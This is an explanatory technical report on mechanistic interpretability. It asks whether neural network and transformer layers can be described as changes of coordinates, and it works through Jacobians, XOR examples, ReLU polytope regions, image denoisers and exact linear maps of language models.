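# Reading a Neural Network's Layers as Explicit Changes of Coordinates

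## What a layer does and what a change of coordinates is

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections on example data. The function consists of layers, each of which takes in one list of numbers and returns another. The last list is the answer, such as scores for the possible labels of a picture or for every word that might come next in a text. Anyone with access to the network can print out the lists in between, but they mean very little to a person. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rewrite them, layer by layer, in coordinates that a person can follow. Whether this can succeed depends in part on distinguishing what a layer does to a list of numbers from what a person does when they rewrite the same list in different coordinates.

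### The network as a chain of maps

The list of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input is the activation vector at that layer. A list of two numbers fixes a point in a plane, and in the same way a list of 512 numbers fixes a point in a space of 512 dimensions. With x(i) for the activation vector at layer i, the whole network is a chain of maps,

x(i+1) = f_i(x(i)),

which is the starting point of *Coordinate Free Interpretability Theory*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. In the plainest networks every map has the same form, which Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong (2019), in *Mathematics for Machine Learning*, write as σ(Wx + b). The weight matrix W turns the incoming vector into a set of weighted sums, the vector b shifts each sum by a constant, and the activation function σ then acts on every entry separately. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU,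 which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. That small step matters a great deal. Without it, any number of layers in a row would collapse into a single matrix and a single shift.

Language models use a more elaborate layout, the transformer. The text first goes through a splitter that cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token receives a learned vector, its embedding. From there on, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treat the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in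 large ones. Because layers only ever add, the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have contributed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this sum as

h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ,

where the two terms in brackets stand for the outputs of the two halves of a transformer layer.

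The first half, attention, moves information between token positions through several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head copies from is entirely separable from what it copies. Once the attention weights are known, the rest of the head involves only matrix multiplication.

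The second half, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the stream vector h, typically to four times its length, the activation function σ acts on each entry, and the matrix W₂ brings the result back to the stream's size. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) calls each entry of the longer vector a "neuron", and this report uses the word the same way for transformers.

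Normalisation, in its classic form, subtracts from a vector the mean of its entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale and shift. The spread depends on the input, so normalisation is not a matrix multiplication. For any one input, though, the spread is a single number, so Barez and colleagues fold most of the operation into the neighbouring matrices. The unembedding comes after the last layer and is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model normalises the final stream vector, multiplies it by the unembedding to get a score for every token, and applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

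Despite its name, the unembedding matrix does not reverse the embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. If the second matrix reversed the first, this model would return the token it received. When trained to predict text, the model can at best approximate how often one token follows another, so that "Barack" leads to "Obama". Even this very small model therefore does more than write its input in another form.

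### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms of a network's parameters and activation vectors, how the network arrives at its output. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software, where one breaks the thing into parts, forms hypotheses about what each part is for, and tests them. The comparison goes back at least to Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which likens the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to its memory. A program's memory is intelligible only when divided into variables, and Olah thinks dividing activation vectors in the same way is essential to mechanistic interpretability. The counterpart of a variable is a feature,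 a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. This definition is loose. Olah remarks that if any function of the input may count, a mixture of "car" and "cat" is as good a feature as "car". Barez and colleagues use the word for the geometric structure in activation space rather than the property, and they add a causal requirement that strengthening or suppressing the structure should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads work together to let a model learn from patterns in its own prompt.

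### Basis, coordinates and the Jacobian

If features are directions, the obvious way to make an activation vector readable is to write it in terms of those directions. Linear algebra makes this precise with the idea of a basis. A basis of an n-dimensional space is a set of n vectors that can be scaled and added to produce every vector in the space in exactly one way. The scaling factors that produce a vector are its coordinates in that basis. When a vector is written as an ordinary list of numbers, those numbers are its coordinates in the standard basis, whose vectors point along the axes. A basis has only n vectors, which becomes a difficulty if networks store more features than they have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

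The point (3,1) in the plane has coordinates (2,1) in the basis of vectors (1,1) and (1,−1), because two of the first vector plus one of the second make (3,1). The first new coordinate is the average of the two original coordinates, and the second is half their difference.

A map is linear if it preserves addition and scaling, and once a basis is chosen, a matrix describes it completely. An affine map is a linear map followed by a constant shift, like Wx + b. ReLU is neither, since ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 but ReLU(1 + (−1)) = ReLU(0) = 0.

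The linear map that swaps the two axes sends (3,1) to (1,3). In the standard basis its matrix has the rows (0,1) and (1,0), and each output number depends on the other input number. In the new basis the same map sends (2,1) to (2,−1), keeping the average and changing the sign of the difference. Its matrix is now diagonal, with entries 1 and −1, so the map just multiplies each coordinate by the matching entry. Deisenroth and colleagues use the same basis on the matrix with rows (2,1) and (1,2), which becomes diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so the map triples the average and leaves the difference alone. They also give the general formula. If S and T are the matrices that translate new coordinates into old ones for the input and the output, then a map with matrix A has the matrix T⁻¹AS in the new coordinates. Not every map can be made diagonal if the input and output must use the same basis.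 For example, a quarter-turn of the plane turns every nonzero vector off its own line, so no real basis makes it diagonal.

For maps that are not linear, the nearest thing to a matrix is the Jacobian, which says how a small change in a layer's input changes a later output, near one given point. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which output j changes with input k. Near a point p,

f(x) ≈ f(p) + J(p)(x − p),

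and the approximation gets worse as x moves away from p. The Jacobian of several layers in a row is the product of their separate Jacobians, each taken at the point that the input has reached by then.

### Redescription and computation

In the example, one step turned (3,1) into (2,1), and another turned (3,1) into (1,3). Both steps apply an invertible matrix to a pair of numbers, but (2,1) is the same point in new coordinates, while (1,3) is a different point. From here on, "change of coordinates" always means the first kind of step. It is reversible, so it loses no information, and it computes nothing. A network computes when it moves points, merges distinct points, or discards a direction.

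*Coordinate Free Interpretability Theory* gives the rule for rewriting a network without altering its behaviour. Any reversible map g can be used to describe the activation vector at layer i as g(x(i)). The step f that leads into the layer then becomes g∘f, which means "first f, then g". The step that leads out becomes f∘g⁻¹, which undoes g and then applies that step's own f. Because g⁻¹ cancels g, the network gives the same output for every input. Elhage and colleagues use a case of this when they observe that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A rotation is convenient here because it is linear, so it can act on each layer's contribution separately and the contributions still add up. This is not true of a curved g.

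A reversible step is a redescription only if a later step cancels it. When someone rewrites a layer by g, they also rewrite the next layer to compensate. But if the network's own weights swap two axes, the point moves unless later weights happen to swap them back.

A single layer can both change coordinates and merge points. Suppose a layer first multiplies by the matrix that turns standard coordinates into average and half-difference, and then applies ReLU. The input (3,1) becomes (2,1), so for this input the layer only renames the point. The input (1,3) has average 2 and half-difference −1, and ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so the output is (2,0). The input (0,4) also becomes (2,0), because ReLU merges points along the half-difference axis that the matrix introduced. A good description of the layer is that it re-expresses two numbers as their average and half-difference, then discards the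 half-difference whenever the second number is larger. The Jacobian has rank 2 at (3,1), where a small movement of the input in any direction changes the output, but only rank 1 at (1,3).

Rank is one of the few properties of a layer that no change of coordinates can alter. Choosing coordinates before and after a layer can turn its Jacobian at a given point into any other matrix of the same shape and rank. The essay therefore argues that, near a single point, rank is the only property that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Over larger regions, changes of coordinates also preserve the pattern in which inputs merge into shared outputs. The essay illustrates this with a function on the values 1 to 5 that has only two distinct outputs. If three inputs share one output and two share the other, no renaming of inputs or outputs can turn it into a function where four inputs share one output and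 the fifth has a different one.

If any change of coordinates is allowed, a reversible layer can be made to look trivial. Suppose that f_i is reversible, and describe its output in the coordinates given by g, the inverse of f_i. The layer then becomes the identity, the map that does nothing, and its computation moves into the next step, which is now f_(i+1)∘f_i. The essay makes a similar point about sparsity, the property that each output depends on few inputs. Some unrestricted change of coordinates will always make a layer sparse, so finding one tells us nothing about the network. An informative description has to restrict g in some way, for example to one linear map that serves for all inputs, or to a privileged basis, one that the architecture or the training singles out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* offers some evidence that trained transformers have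 a privileged basis, even in the stream that Elhage and colleagues could rotate freely.

Whole language models lose very little information, so their computation cannot be found simply by looking for places where they lose it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors at the last token, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. For two given prompts, the distance between the final vectors is a real-analytic function of the parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of negligible size. Some setting of the parameters keeps the prompts apart, which rules out the first case, and gradient descent does not push the parameters into the negligible set. Nikolaou and colleagues found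 no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from one layer's vectors at all positions, by trying candidate tokens at each position in turn until the vector matches.

The theorem is compatible with the merging described above mainly because prompts are a finite set of points in an enormous space. Classic normalisation does merge vectors, since adding 5 to every entry leaves the result unchanged. But a map can flatten the space without sending two prompts to exactly the same point, just as the shadows of a few scattered pebbles seldom coincide. The theorem also assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but this is a lesser reason. A step can also compute something new without losing information. Suppose a step keeps the first of two yes-or-no values and replaces the second with whether the two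 differ. The original pair can still be recovered, yet no weighted sum of the old entries with a cut-off could have produced the new second entry. Whether a later layer can use a piece of information depends on how the vector represents it, so a network can do much of its work by rearranging information without discarding it.

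## The proposal to describe each layer as a remapping of space

If a network works largely by rearranging information, one way to explain it is to describe where each layer moves the points it receives and what that makes easier for the next layer. Chris Olah gave an early version of this idea in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), an essay about networks small enough to draw.

### Three versions of the idea

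Most of Olah's examples have two neurons per layer, so a whole activation space can be drawn on a page. In one example, the network separates two slightly entangled spirals. Its last step can only draw a straight line, and no straight line separates the original spirals, so four hidden layers bend the plane until one does. Each layer computes tanh(Wx + b), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. Olah proves that if such a layer has as many outputs as inputs and W has an inverse, then the layer is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. He proves this by inverting the steps one at a time, applying the inverse of tanh to each entry, subtracting b and multiplying by the inverse of W. A homeomorphism can stretch and squash a space, but it never tears it, folds it or glues parts of it together, and the same is true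 of any number of such layers in a row.

The theorem implies that some tasks are impossible for narrow networks. For example, if class A lies in a disc of radius 1/3 around the origin and class B lies in a ring around it, a network of this kind with two neurons per layer can't separate them, however deep it is. As long as every W has an inverse, the image of the ring still surrounds the image of the disc, so no line can separate them. If some W has no inverse, it flattens the plane, and parts of A land on top of parts of B. The network that Olah trained on this problem got stuck at about 80 per cent accuracy, but adding a third neuron makes the problem easy.

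Olah also gives a one-dimensional version, in which A is the middle of a line and B is the two ends. Two neurons are enough to separate them. One switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, which bends the line into a curve in the plane. A is the part of the curve where the first neuron is on and the second is off.

Three years later, Hauser and Ray, in *Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks*, expressed the idea in terms of differential geometry. They start from the data manifold, the set of possible inputs seen as a curved surface inside a larger space. A coordinate system gives every point on the surface its own list of numbers, continuously and reversibly. For pictures, the pixel values are one such system, and the activation vector at each layer is another. They use "coordinate transformation" to mean the layer itself, which turns the previous layer's list for a picture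 into a new list for the same picture. On this reading, the picture stays at the same point on the manifold while its coordinates change from layer to layer, until a flat cut can separate the classes.

This is a wider use of the term than the one adopted above, since no later step undoes the changes made by Hauser and Ray's layers. The next layer receives the activation vectors at their new positions, so "remapping" is a safer word. Some later writers use the term even more loosely. In *Deep Manifold Part 2*, Ma and Shi (2025) compare a layer's operation to a coordinate transformation, but they also describe coordinates that change with every weight update. Those changes happen during training, not when a trained network processes an input.

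Curved coordinates distort distances, and Hauser and Ray have a way to keep track of this. They measure distance in the ordinary way at the output and ask what the same distance looks like further back. A small step dx at an earlier layer becomes the step J dx at the output, where J is the Jacobian of all the layers in between. Its squared length is

ds² = (J dx)ᵀ(J dx) = dxᵀ(JᵀJ)dx.

The pulled-back metric, JᵀJ, gives the size at the output of any small change to the input. In Hauser and Ray's spiral experiment, equal circles at the output correspond to distorted ellipses at the input. However, the metric varies from point to point and does not show what any direction represents.

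The LessWrong essay *Zoom Out* applies the idea to interpretability. Its title responds to *Zoom In*, the article in which Olah and colleagues proposed features and circuits as the things to look for. *Zoom Out* argues that this was a natural but mistaken way to understand networks, and proposes looking at whole distributions of inputs. In a network that labels pictures as cats or dogs, one region of image space holds all the cat pictures, another holds the dog pictures, and ambiguous animals connect the two. Each layer rotates, slides, scales and skews the space, and its activation function then folds or squashes whatever has landed on the negative side of an axis. The essay calls the result a "semantic mapping". On this view, interpretability means working out what the spaces between mappings mean and what each mapping changes, and a concept is a boundary around certain locations. Meaning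 depends on position, and on direction only locally if at all. For example, if (1,0) is the output for a cat, nothing in the training makes (10,0) mean "ten times as cat-like".

The essay reports no experiments, and its author admits that the new definition of a feature is fuzzy. Leaving neurons out is also difficult because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so where a layer folds space depends on the neurons' axes. Rotating the vectors just before the ReLU changes which points end up on top of each other. A full description of the mapping therefore has to mention the neurons, even if they turn out to be poor units of meaning. The readable explanation in Olah's one-dimensional example was also about two neurons.

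Olah has moved away from the 2014 approach. In a comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an online post based on his essay, he wrote that he had made little progress with topology after a decade of trying, and had done better with the idea that features are directions. His verdict carries some weight because he tried hardest to make the approach work. But topology leaves out all distances and directions, which are most of what one would want to know about a layer, so his verdict is weaker evidence against a geometric account that includes them, like Hauser and Ray's or the one in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a recent series from the interpretability company Goodfire.

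### XOR by hand

The online textbook chapter *multilayer perceptrons* calls each hidden layer "a learned change of coordinates" and draws this lesson from a network for XOR, or "exclusive or". XOR takes two values, x and y, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ. A weighted sum fails here because it gives y the same weight in every case, whereas the output has to rise with y when x is 0 and fall with y when x is 1. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville work through the standard solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*. It has two hidden neurons,

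h1 = ReLU(x + y) and h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1),

and the output h1 − 2h2.

| Input (x, y) | x + y | Hidden vector (h1, h2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | 0 |

The layer maps both (0,1) and (1,0) to (1,0), so the input can't be recovered from the hidden vector alone. Because it merges points, the layer cannot be a pure change of coordinates, even in Hauser and Ray's wide sense. They call ReLU in general "not a proper coordinate transformation". The pulled-back metric shows the same failure. Where x + y lies between 0 and 1, the Jacobian of the hidden layer has rows (1,1) and (0,0), so every entry of JᵀJ is 1. A small step along (1,−1) then has a squared length proportional to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, whereas under a proper metric every nonzero step has a positive length.

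The weight matrix causes the merging here, not ReLU. Both neurons depend only on the sum x + y, so the matrix has two identical rows and no inverse, and it flattens the plane onto a line before ReLU acts. ReLU then bends that line. Before the bend, the four inputs sit at three places on a straight line, and the output would have to rise and then fall along it, which a weighted sum cannot do. After the bend, the line has a corner at (1,0), and a weighted sum can produce the required output, which equals x + y until x + y reaches 1, and 2 − (x + y) from there on. So the network adds its inputs and gives a high output when the sum is close to 1.

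A follow-up to *Zoom Out*, *semantic topological spaces*, has a section headed "Each layer does nothing or throws something away". It names two ways to lose information, projecting onto fewer dimensions and folding, and attributes projecting to layers with fewer outputs than inputs. But the XOR layer has two inputs and two outputs, and it still projects. The "does nothing" half of the heading is a bigger problem. If the first neuron uses x + 1.01y, and ReLU is replaced with "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, then the weight matrix and the activation function both have inverses. The layer is now reversible over the whole plane, yet the network's outputs for the four inputs in the table are 0.02, 1.01, 1 and 0.01, which are still close to XOR.

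The new network solves XOR almost as exactly as the old one. Its hidden layer leaves the topology of the input space unchanged, but it moves two inputs from about 1.41 apart to 0.01 apart. A test for exact reversibility would put the two networks in opposite classes, even though both solve XOR by bringing these two inputs together.

### What residual connections and attention change

A layer can also use ReLU without losing information if it is wide enough. For example, two neurons that compute ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) together preserve t, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. According to *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020), a single ReLU layer needs at least twice as many neurons as input dimensions to keep all inputs distinct. The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP is usually that wide, but width alone doesn't guarantee that inputs stay distinct, and the MLP's second matrix reduces the number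 of dimensions again.

The transformer then adds that result to the stream. This residual connection does not guarantee that the step is reversible, even though the old vector is part of the sum. For example, the residual layer x + ReLU(−2x) equals the absolute value of x, so it sends both 1 and −1 to 1. Hauser and Ray therefore overstate the case when they say that a residual network with ReLU is bijective, meaning that it pairs inputs and outputs one to one.

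Hauser and Ray's claim does hold when each layer takes a small enough step. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) shows that y = x + g(x) is invertible if g has a Lipschitz constant below 1. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two points. One can recover x by starting with y as a guess and repeatedly replacing the guess with y − g(guess). Each repetition multiplies the error by at most the Lipschitz constant. Hauser and Ray mostly consider an idealised network of L layers, each of which takes 1/L of a full step, and such a network meets the condition if it has enough layers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, g(x) = 2x doubles distances, yet x + g(x) = 3x is invertible. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) applies the same condition to attention. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the condition,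 either for attention blocks or for the residual blocks in the 2018 paper.

A more basic problem is that no single map of the stream's space can describe attention, which can send the same vector at the same position to different places in different prompts. One can picture an MLP as a fixed remapping of that space because it treats each position separately. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) treats each position as a system with many inputs and one output, and describes transformers as much harder to characterise geometrically than plain ReLU networks.

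Concatenating the vectors at all positions makes the layer a map again. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a stream of 4,000 dimensions is then one point in a space of four million dimensions, and a prompt of 1,001 tokens is in a different space. *Zoom Out*, written before its author had studied transformers closely, tentatively suggests that they amount to a very large plain network with special rules for the weights. This is true of convolutional networks, where the rules set distant weights to zero and make the others share values. But attention computes its mixing weights from each prompt, so no fixed matrix can replace them.

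Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless proved that whole transformers give different prompts different vectors at the last token. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) looked for collisions layer by layer in language models of the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families. He found none in full precision or when he rounded the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. He also estimated how far the last vector moves for each token that differs between two prompts. For the hardest pairs this distance shrinks as prompts get longer, which resembles the near-merging in the leaky XOR network.

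None of this makes a transformer's layers readable. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that computing the input efficiently from the last layer's vectors is still the hard part. Reversibility also isn't evidence that the network has learned anything, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that untrained transformers are almost surely reversible at every layer.

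### The argument in premises

The three versions differ in vocabulary, but as a programme for interpretability they rest on much the same argument:

1. At every layer, the state of the network is a point in a space.
2. Every layer is a map from one such space to the next.
3. In suitable coordinates, each of these maps is simple.
4. Researchers can find those coordinates.
5. The simple steps compose into an explanation of the whole network.

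States are points and layers are maps by definition, and the same is true of any ordinary program, such as one that calculates income tax. *Zoom Out* also makes the substantive claim that regions of the space carry meaning. But in a comment under the follow-up post, its author distinguishes the space of possible pixel values from the space of scenes a camera could capture, and admits having no formal definition of either.

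The claim about simple maps is trivial if any coordinates are allowed, because the right choice turns any reversible layer into the identity. Requiring linear coordinates does not always fix this. A chain of purely linear layers always has bases in which every layer passes some coordinates on unchanged and sets the rest to zero, but those coordinates may not mean anything to anyone. The claim becomes interesting only if the coordinates must also be meaningful. The output coordinates of one layer are also the input coordinates of the next, so a choice that simplifies one layer may complicate the other.

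The coordinates that suit a person may also differ from the ones the network uses. Hauser and Ray remark that spirals would be easy to separate in polar coordinates, which give each point's distance from the centre and its angle. Their networks struggled with spirals because tanh layers can't produce such coordinates directly. Explaining one of these networks in terms of angles might therefore describe the task well but be wrong about how the network works.

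Researchers can find good coordinates in a very small transformer. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a model with one attention head, one MLP and a two-dimensional stream. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and after every plus sign it has to produce the most recent even number. Its error rate fell from about 90 per cent to nearly zero over 20,000 training steps. With 12 tokens and 8 positions, the attention head can receive only 96 different vectors, and Mahajne and Moldwin plot all of them.

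The plots show how the model does this. The token embeddings of the even numbers are far apart, those of the odd numbers are bunched together, and that of the plus sign is far from both groups. The position embeddings are arranged in order from the earliest position to the latest. In the space where attention compares queries with keys, the plus sign's queries lie near the keys of even numbers and far from those of odd numbers, and the ordering of the positions lets the head favour recent ones. The value that attention returns then moves the plus sign's vector towards the region where the output layer predicts the right number. The bunching of the odd numbers is another case of near-merging. Keeping them apart would do little to improve the model's predictions, because it never has to repeat an odd number after a plus sign.

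Mahajne and Moldwin carried out the proposal in full, and it worked. But they didn't have to search for coordinates, because any two coordinates of a plane make a readable plot. Researchers studying a stream with thousands of dimensions would have to search, and a small model offers little evidence about whether they would succeed.

The last premise, that the simple steps compose, holds automatically if every step is exact, but it can fail if the steps are approximate, because errors can grow from layer to layer. If each layer stretches errors by a factor of only 1.1, fifty layers magnify a mistake in the first one more than a hundredfold. Even exact steps may combine into a description too large for anyone to understand, such as eighty layers with several thousand labelled coordinates each. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether meaningful coordinates exist that make the layers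 simple, whether anyone can find them in a large model, and whether the combined steps still explain anything.

### Criteria for success

An attempt can fail at any of these points, so separate criteria are useful. A description of a layer should be explicit, meaning that it gives the coordinates and the map as formulas or matrices. Olah's theorem guarantees that each layer has an inverse, but on its own it doesn't describe any particular layer. The description should also be legible, meaning that a person can say what each coordinate stands for and that there are few enough coordinates to follow. A printout of the stream, for example, is completely explicit but not legible.

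The description should be faithful, which means that its steps match the network's own. For example, the rule "answer 1 if the inputs differ" gets all four XOR cases right, but the network instead checks whether the sum of the inputs is close to 1. At (0.5, 0.5) the inputs are equal, so the rule gives 0, while the network outputs 1.

Next, a description should hold across inputs, or at least come with a clear statement of where it holds. Around almost any input, a ReLU network is exactly an affine map, but the map changes from one region of inputs to another. Finally, descriptions should compose across layers. Each has to start from the coordinates in which the previous one ended, with errors small enough that the combined description is still accurate at the output. The XOR network and the two-dimensional transformer do well on the other four criteria, but they barely test composition because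 the first has only one hidden layer and the second only one transformer block.

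## Exact linear maps that hold for one input

An explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for one input rather than all of them. For a ReLU network, one matrix and one constant vector are enough to reproduce the output for a given input exactly, and in 2025 a related method produced exact matrices for large language models. Both results are mathematically correct, but it is less clear how much they explain, because there is always a matrix that turns a given nonzero vector into another given vector.

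### Regions of a ReLU network

For a given input, each neuron in a ReLU network is either on, with a positive weighted sum, or off. As long as no neuron switches, ReLU just multiplies each entry by 1 or 0. Every step is then affine, and so is the whole chain. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, write the result for an input y as

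f(y) = A_y y + b_y,

where the matrix A_y is the network's Jacobian at y and the vector b_y collects the effects of all the constants. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off neurons share the same A and b. Each neuron's state amounts to a linear inequality that these inputs satisfy, and *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) uses this to prove that they form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional equivalent of a polygon without dents.

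The XOR network, whose output is ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1), has three such regions.

| Region | Neurons on | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y below 0 | none | 0 | (0, 0) |
| x + y between 0 and 1 | first | x + y | (1, 1) |
| x + y above 1 | both | 2 − x − y | (−1, −1) |

Only three of the four on/off patterns can occur, because the second neuron is never on while the first is off. Explaining XOR requires both maps with nonzero slope and the border between them. Neither slope is enough alone. At (1,1), for instance, the slope shows only that a small increase in either input lowers the output. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) lie on the border, where both maps give 1 but the network has no Jacobian.

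Listing every region is practical only for small networks. According to *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), the number of regions grows exponentially with both the input dimension and the number of layers if the layers are wider than the input. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an algorithm that can find all the regions of a network with thousands of neurons, but most modern networks have at least ten times as many neurons.

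### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose using these regions as units of explanation. They criticize the use of directions because a direction's effect depends on how far along it a vector lies. In a network without activation functions or constants, doubling an activation vector would double every score without changing their ranking. But when they scaled up the hidden activation vector for a picture of a cougar in the image classifier InceptionV1, the classification changed to "cheetah" because later neurons had switched on or off.

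Black and colleagues label each region with a spline code, a list with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Two regions that share a border differ only in whether one neuron is on, so their maps are usually similar. They therefore suggest that a feature might be a group of neighbouring regions.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" describes three tests of this idea. The first clustered activation vectors from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 Small, and most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the spline codes also worked. However, directions found with a standard factorisation method also mostly had one meaning each, even though a strong version of the polytope lens predicts that their meaning should change from region to region.

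Next, they counted the borders between pairs of activation vectors. Pairs from pictures of different classes had more borders between them per unit of distance than pairs from pictures of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network. Finally, they expected labels to change where borders are dense, which was only partly right. Shrinking a vector took it through a dense shell of borders about halfway to the origin, but enlarging it changed the label in places with few borders.

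Black and colleagues admit that they have traded directions that are valid everywhere for ones that are valid only locally, and they are not sure the trade is worth it. They also leave open how to apply this to attention and to smooth activation functions, which blur the borders between regions.

### Image denoisers

Image-denoising networks are a favorable case for explaining a network's output with a local map. Mohan and colleagues removed every additive constant from such networks, mainly so that the networks would handle noise levels outside their training range. This also removes b_y, so f(y) = A_y y exactly. Each row of A_y contains the weights the network uses to average noisy pixels into one denoised pixel. These weights spread across uniform areas but stop at edges, and they cover a wider area as the noise increases.

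A singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of terms s·uvᵀ, gives a more compact description. Each term takes the input's component along the direction v (a right singular vector), multiplies it by the singular value s, and outputs the result along the direction u (a left singular vector). In the denoisers, most singular values are close to zero, so the network keeps only a small fraction of the 1,600 dimensions of a 40 × 40 pixel patch. It keeps fewer as the noise gets stronger.

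Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, turn this into an explicit change of coordinates. The Jacobian of a good denoiser is nearly symmetric, so the directions for reading and writing nearly coincide, and

f(y) = Σ λ_k ⟨y, e_k⟩ e_k.

As a whole, the network expresses the picture in a new basis e_k, shrinks each coordinate by its own factor λ_k, and returns to pixels. The basis vectors look like waves that run along contours and fill uniform areas. Because the matrix is the true Jacobian, small changes to the picture along a basis vector whose factor is near zero barely affect the result. The basis differs from picture to picture, but the differences are simple to describe because the basis follows each picture's geometry. Two denoisers trained on separate sets of about 100,000 images computed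 nearly the same function, so the basis probably reflects the pictures more than the chance details of one training run. However, the formula describes only the whole network, not what individual layers contribute.

### Freezing a language model

Modern language models have no linear regions, because their activation functions are smooth and their attention weights and normalisation vary continuously with the input. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, still obtains an exact matrix for each token of a prompt. The method works because every operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, where x is the input and A(x) is a matrix that depends on it. Golden runs the model on a prompt, records the value of each A(x), and then treats it as a constant.

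| Operation | Part that Golden freezes | Part that can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, x/√var(x) | the divisor | x |
| Swish activation, x · sigmoid(βx) | the sigmoid factor | x |
| SwiGLU activation, Swish(Wx) times Zx, entry by entry | Swish(Wx) | Zx |
| Attention, softmax weights times values | the softmax weights | the values |

The models also have no additive constants in their linear layers, so the frozen model is a network of matrix multiplications and additions. Golden differentiates it to get the "detached" Jacobian J⁺, which takes its name from the programming command that excludes a quantity from differentiation. It consists of one matrix per input token, and

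y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + J_k⁺x_k,

where the x's are the token embeddings and y is the final vector, from which the model computes its scores for the next token.

A one-dimensional example shows how such a map differs from the ordinary Jacobian. If we write x² as x·x and freeze the first factor at 3, we get the linear map 3x, which gives the correct value, 9, at x = 3. The derivative there is 6, so multiplying it by the input gives 18, and we must subtract 9 to get the correct value. But the derivative better predicts the effect of small changes in the input. At x = 3.1, the true value is 9.61, the tangent line 6x − 9 gives 9.6, and the frozen map gives 9.3.

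In a transformer, the ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output very poorly. Ali, Schnake and colleagues explain in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) that this is partly because normalisation cancels changes in a vector's length, so the Jacobian of normalisation sends the vector itself almost to zero. Before Golden, they froze attention weights and normalisation to calculate how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) writes out the same two steps and links them to the way Elhage and colleagues made attention linear. Golden also freezes the activation functions and computes the full matrices for large models.

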